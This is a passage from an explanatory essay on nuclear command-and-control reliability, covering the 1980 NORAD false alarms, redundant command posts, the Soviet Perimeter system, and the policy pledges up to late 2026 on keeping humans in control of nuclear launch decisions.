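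Even when an aircraft can launch a missile, the Air Force still needs to know whether someone has broken into the missile's silo. *Out of Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes an early report that security features built into the missile system had also gone offline. The Air Force maintained that other safety, security and command systems remained available throughout. Security teams still had to check all 50 sites for intruders in person, which took several hours, far longer than the fault itself.

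John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, called the event a serious reliability problem. Over 300 24-hour shifts, he had seen a single missile lose contact three or four times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that rate, 50 missiles would almost never lose contact together by chance. One badly fitted card could disconnect them all because every control centre depended on the same network.

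### Command posts that survive an attack

The United States has long kept command posts in several places so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. In 1980 it had main centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon, an alternate in Maryland, and several aircraft. Hart and Goldwater expected that missiles from submarines could destroy many of the centres on the ground early in a war, leaving the country dependent mainly on aircraft that had taken off in time. Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept one command aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, with a general on board who could take over if its headquarters was destroyed.

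Some invented numbers show both the benefit and the cost of extra command posts. Suppose that each post has a 30% chance of surviving an attack. A country with one post has a 30% chance of still being able to give orders. With five, if their chances are independent, it has

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

or 83%. But suppose that each post also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of sending an order that nobody authorised. Five posts raise that risk to about one in 2,000. The extra posts help with "always" and harm "never", unless each also needs a code or a second person's agreement that it cannot supply by itself.

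Separate command posts are of little use if they all depend on one cable or satellite. The United States therefore has several ways to send orders, including land lines, satellites and radio from aircraft. These can still fail together, because a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electronics over a huge area.

A surviving general also needs permission to act if the president is dead or out of reach. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in such an emergency. Each British prime minister instead writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. An elected leader still makes the choice, but must do so without knowing who will attack or what will survive.

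Delegating the authority to use nuclear weapons gives an enemy less reason to kill the president. But it also leaves the decision to people who may have lost contact with everyone else and may be unable to tell an attack on the capital from a failure of their own radios.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union took this further with a system called Perimeter, which it developed in the 1980s because it feared an American strike on its leaders and command centres. Much about it remains secret. The National Security Archive describes a semi-automatic system that worked roughly as follows:

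1. Perimeter looked for specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders.
2. If the conditions held, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special command rockets.
3. The rockets transmitted launch orders to nuclear missiles still in their silos.

Perimeter was an excellent backup in the engineering sense because its rockets did not need the cables, headquarters or leaders that an attack might have destroyed. Officers also remained in the loop, so the system was not fully automatic, unlike the "doomsday machine" in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

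But those officers would have been in a poor position to refuse. Under Perimeter, the decision would have fallen to them only when they could not reach anyone who might correct a mistake. They would have had very little information beyond what the system gave them, and would probably have believed their country was already in ruins. Blair was uneasy when he learned about Perimeter because it left launch orders to a few people and relied on so much automation.

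Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, defended it. He argued that leaders who know their country can retaliate even after they die have less reason to launch in a hurry when a warning may be false. The argument is strong because a few extra minutes could prevent a war. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, as saying that American planners had built a system that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

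Perimeter could therefore make a mistaken launch less likely while the leaders were alive but more likely once they were out of contact. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how well its sensors could distinguish a nuclear attack from other disasters, which outsiders cannot check. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

### Pledges and laws in late 2026

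Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons at a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024. It was the first time the United States and China had jointly taken this position. The statement does not define human control or include a way to check that either side complies.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning systems. Under the wording of the Biden–Xi statement, a country could still use an AI system to decide whether an attack was under way and then give the president five minutes to respond. Russia did not join either pledge.

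A US law of December 2024 states that, as a matter of policy, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The law is firmer than a joint statement, though Congress can change it. A 2023 bill that would have banned federal spending on autonomous nuclear launches did not pass. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and the United States and Russia voted against it. As of late 2026, no treaty requires a person to approve a nuclear launch.

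The American false alarms would not have broken any of these rules. People were in control throughout, but they received faulty information. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because officers who could see that their sensors were blank still gave weight to random numbers on a screen. He worries that they would find it even harder to dismiss an assessment from an AI system that nobody at headquarters could explain.

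### Skill or luck

Official investigators mostly found the false alarms reassuring. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irreversible step. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses their findings to reject the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. Congress's auditors were less reassured, writing in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Wellerstein (2014), in *Accidents and the bomb*, warns that it is easy to slip into either alarmism or naive trust in official accounts.

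The best-known case for worry is *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in which the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that complex organisations have accidents through interactions nobody foresaw, and that adding safeguards can create more of them. The 1980 alarms fit this argument well because the message that caused them was itself a safeguard, which NORAD sent to make sure a real warning would get through.

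Sagan also found a worse coincidence from the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD could be sure the report was false only after the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

Two independent warning systems should almost never give false alarms at the same time. Suppose each has one convincing false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. Two such alarms overlap if they start within ten minutes of each other, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600 minutes, so an overlap happens about once in 26,000 years. If just 1% of one system's false alarms also appear in the other, an overlap happens about once a century.

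In 1979 and 1980, the US sensors and computers were separate enough for the sensor data to expose the computers' mistakes. But the sensors sometimes gave false or alarming signals too. On 3 October 1979, a radar reported a missile off the coast of Oregon when it had picked up a falling rocket body. Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, the Soviet navy fired four missiles in an exercise, and one initially looked as though it might be heading for the United States. The faulty chip began producing false warnings ten weeks later. If the two had coincided, the sensors would have detected real missiles during a false warning.

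The absence of an accidental nuclear war is also weak evidence of safety. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of an accidental war had been 1% in each of the 77 years since then, the chance of avoiding one would have been

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46.

If the annual risk were 1%, a record as good as ours would still occur almost half the time. That risk would be far too high, but we can't rule it out from the record alone.

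Officers' record of rejecting false alarms has a similar weakness. NORAD and the other command posts held about 3,850 conferences on missile data between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day. Only 147 of them concerned a possible threat to North America, and none of those threats was real. The staff got a lot of practice in rejecting false signals, but someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right just as often. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first. Exercises could partly answer that question if the officers did not know in advance which warnings were meant to be false.
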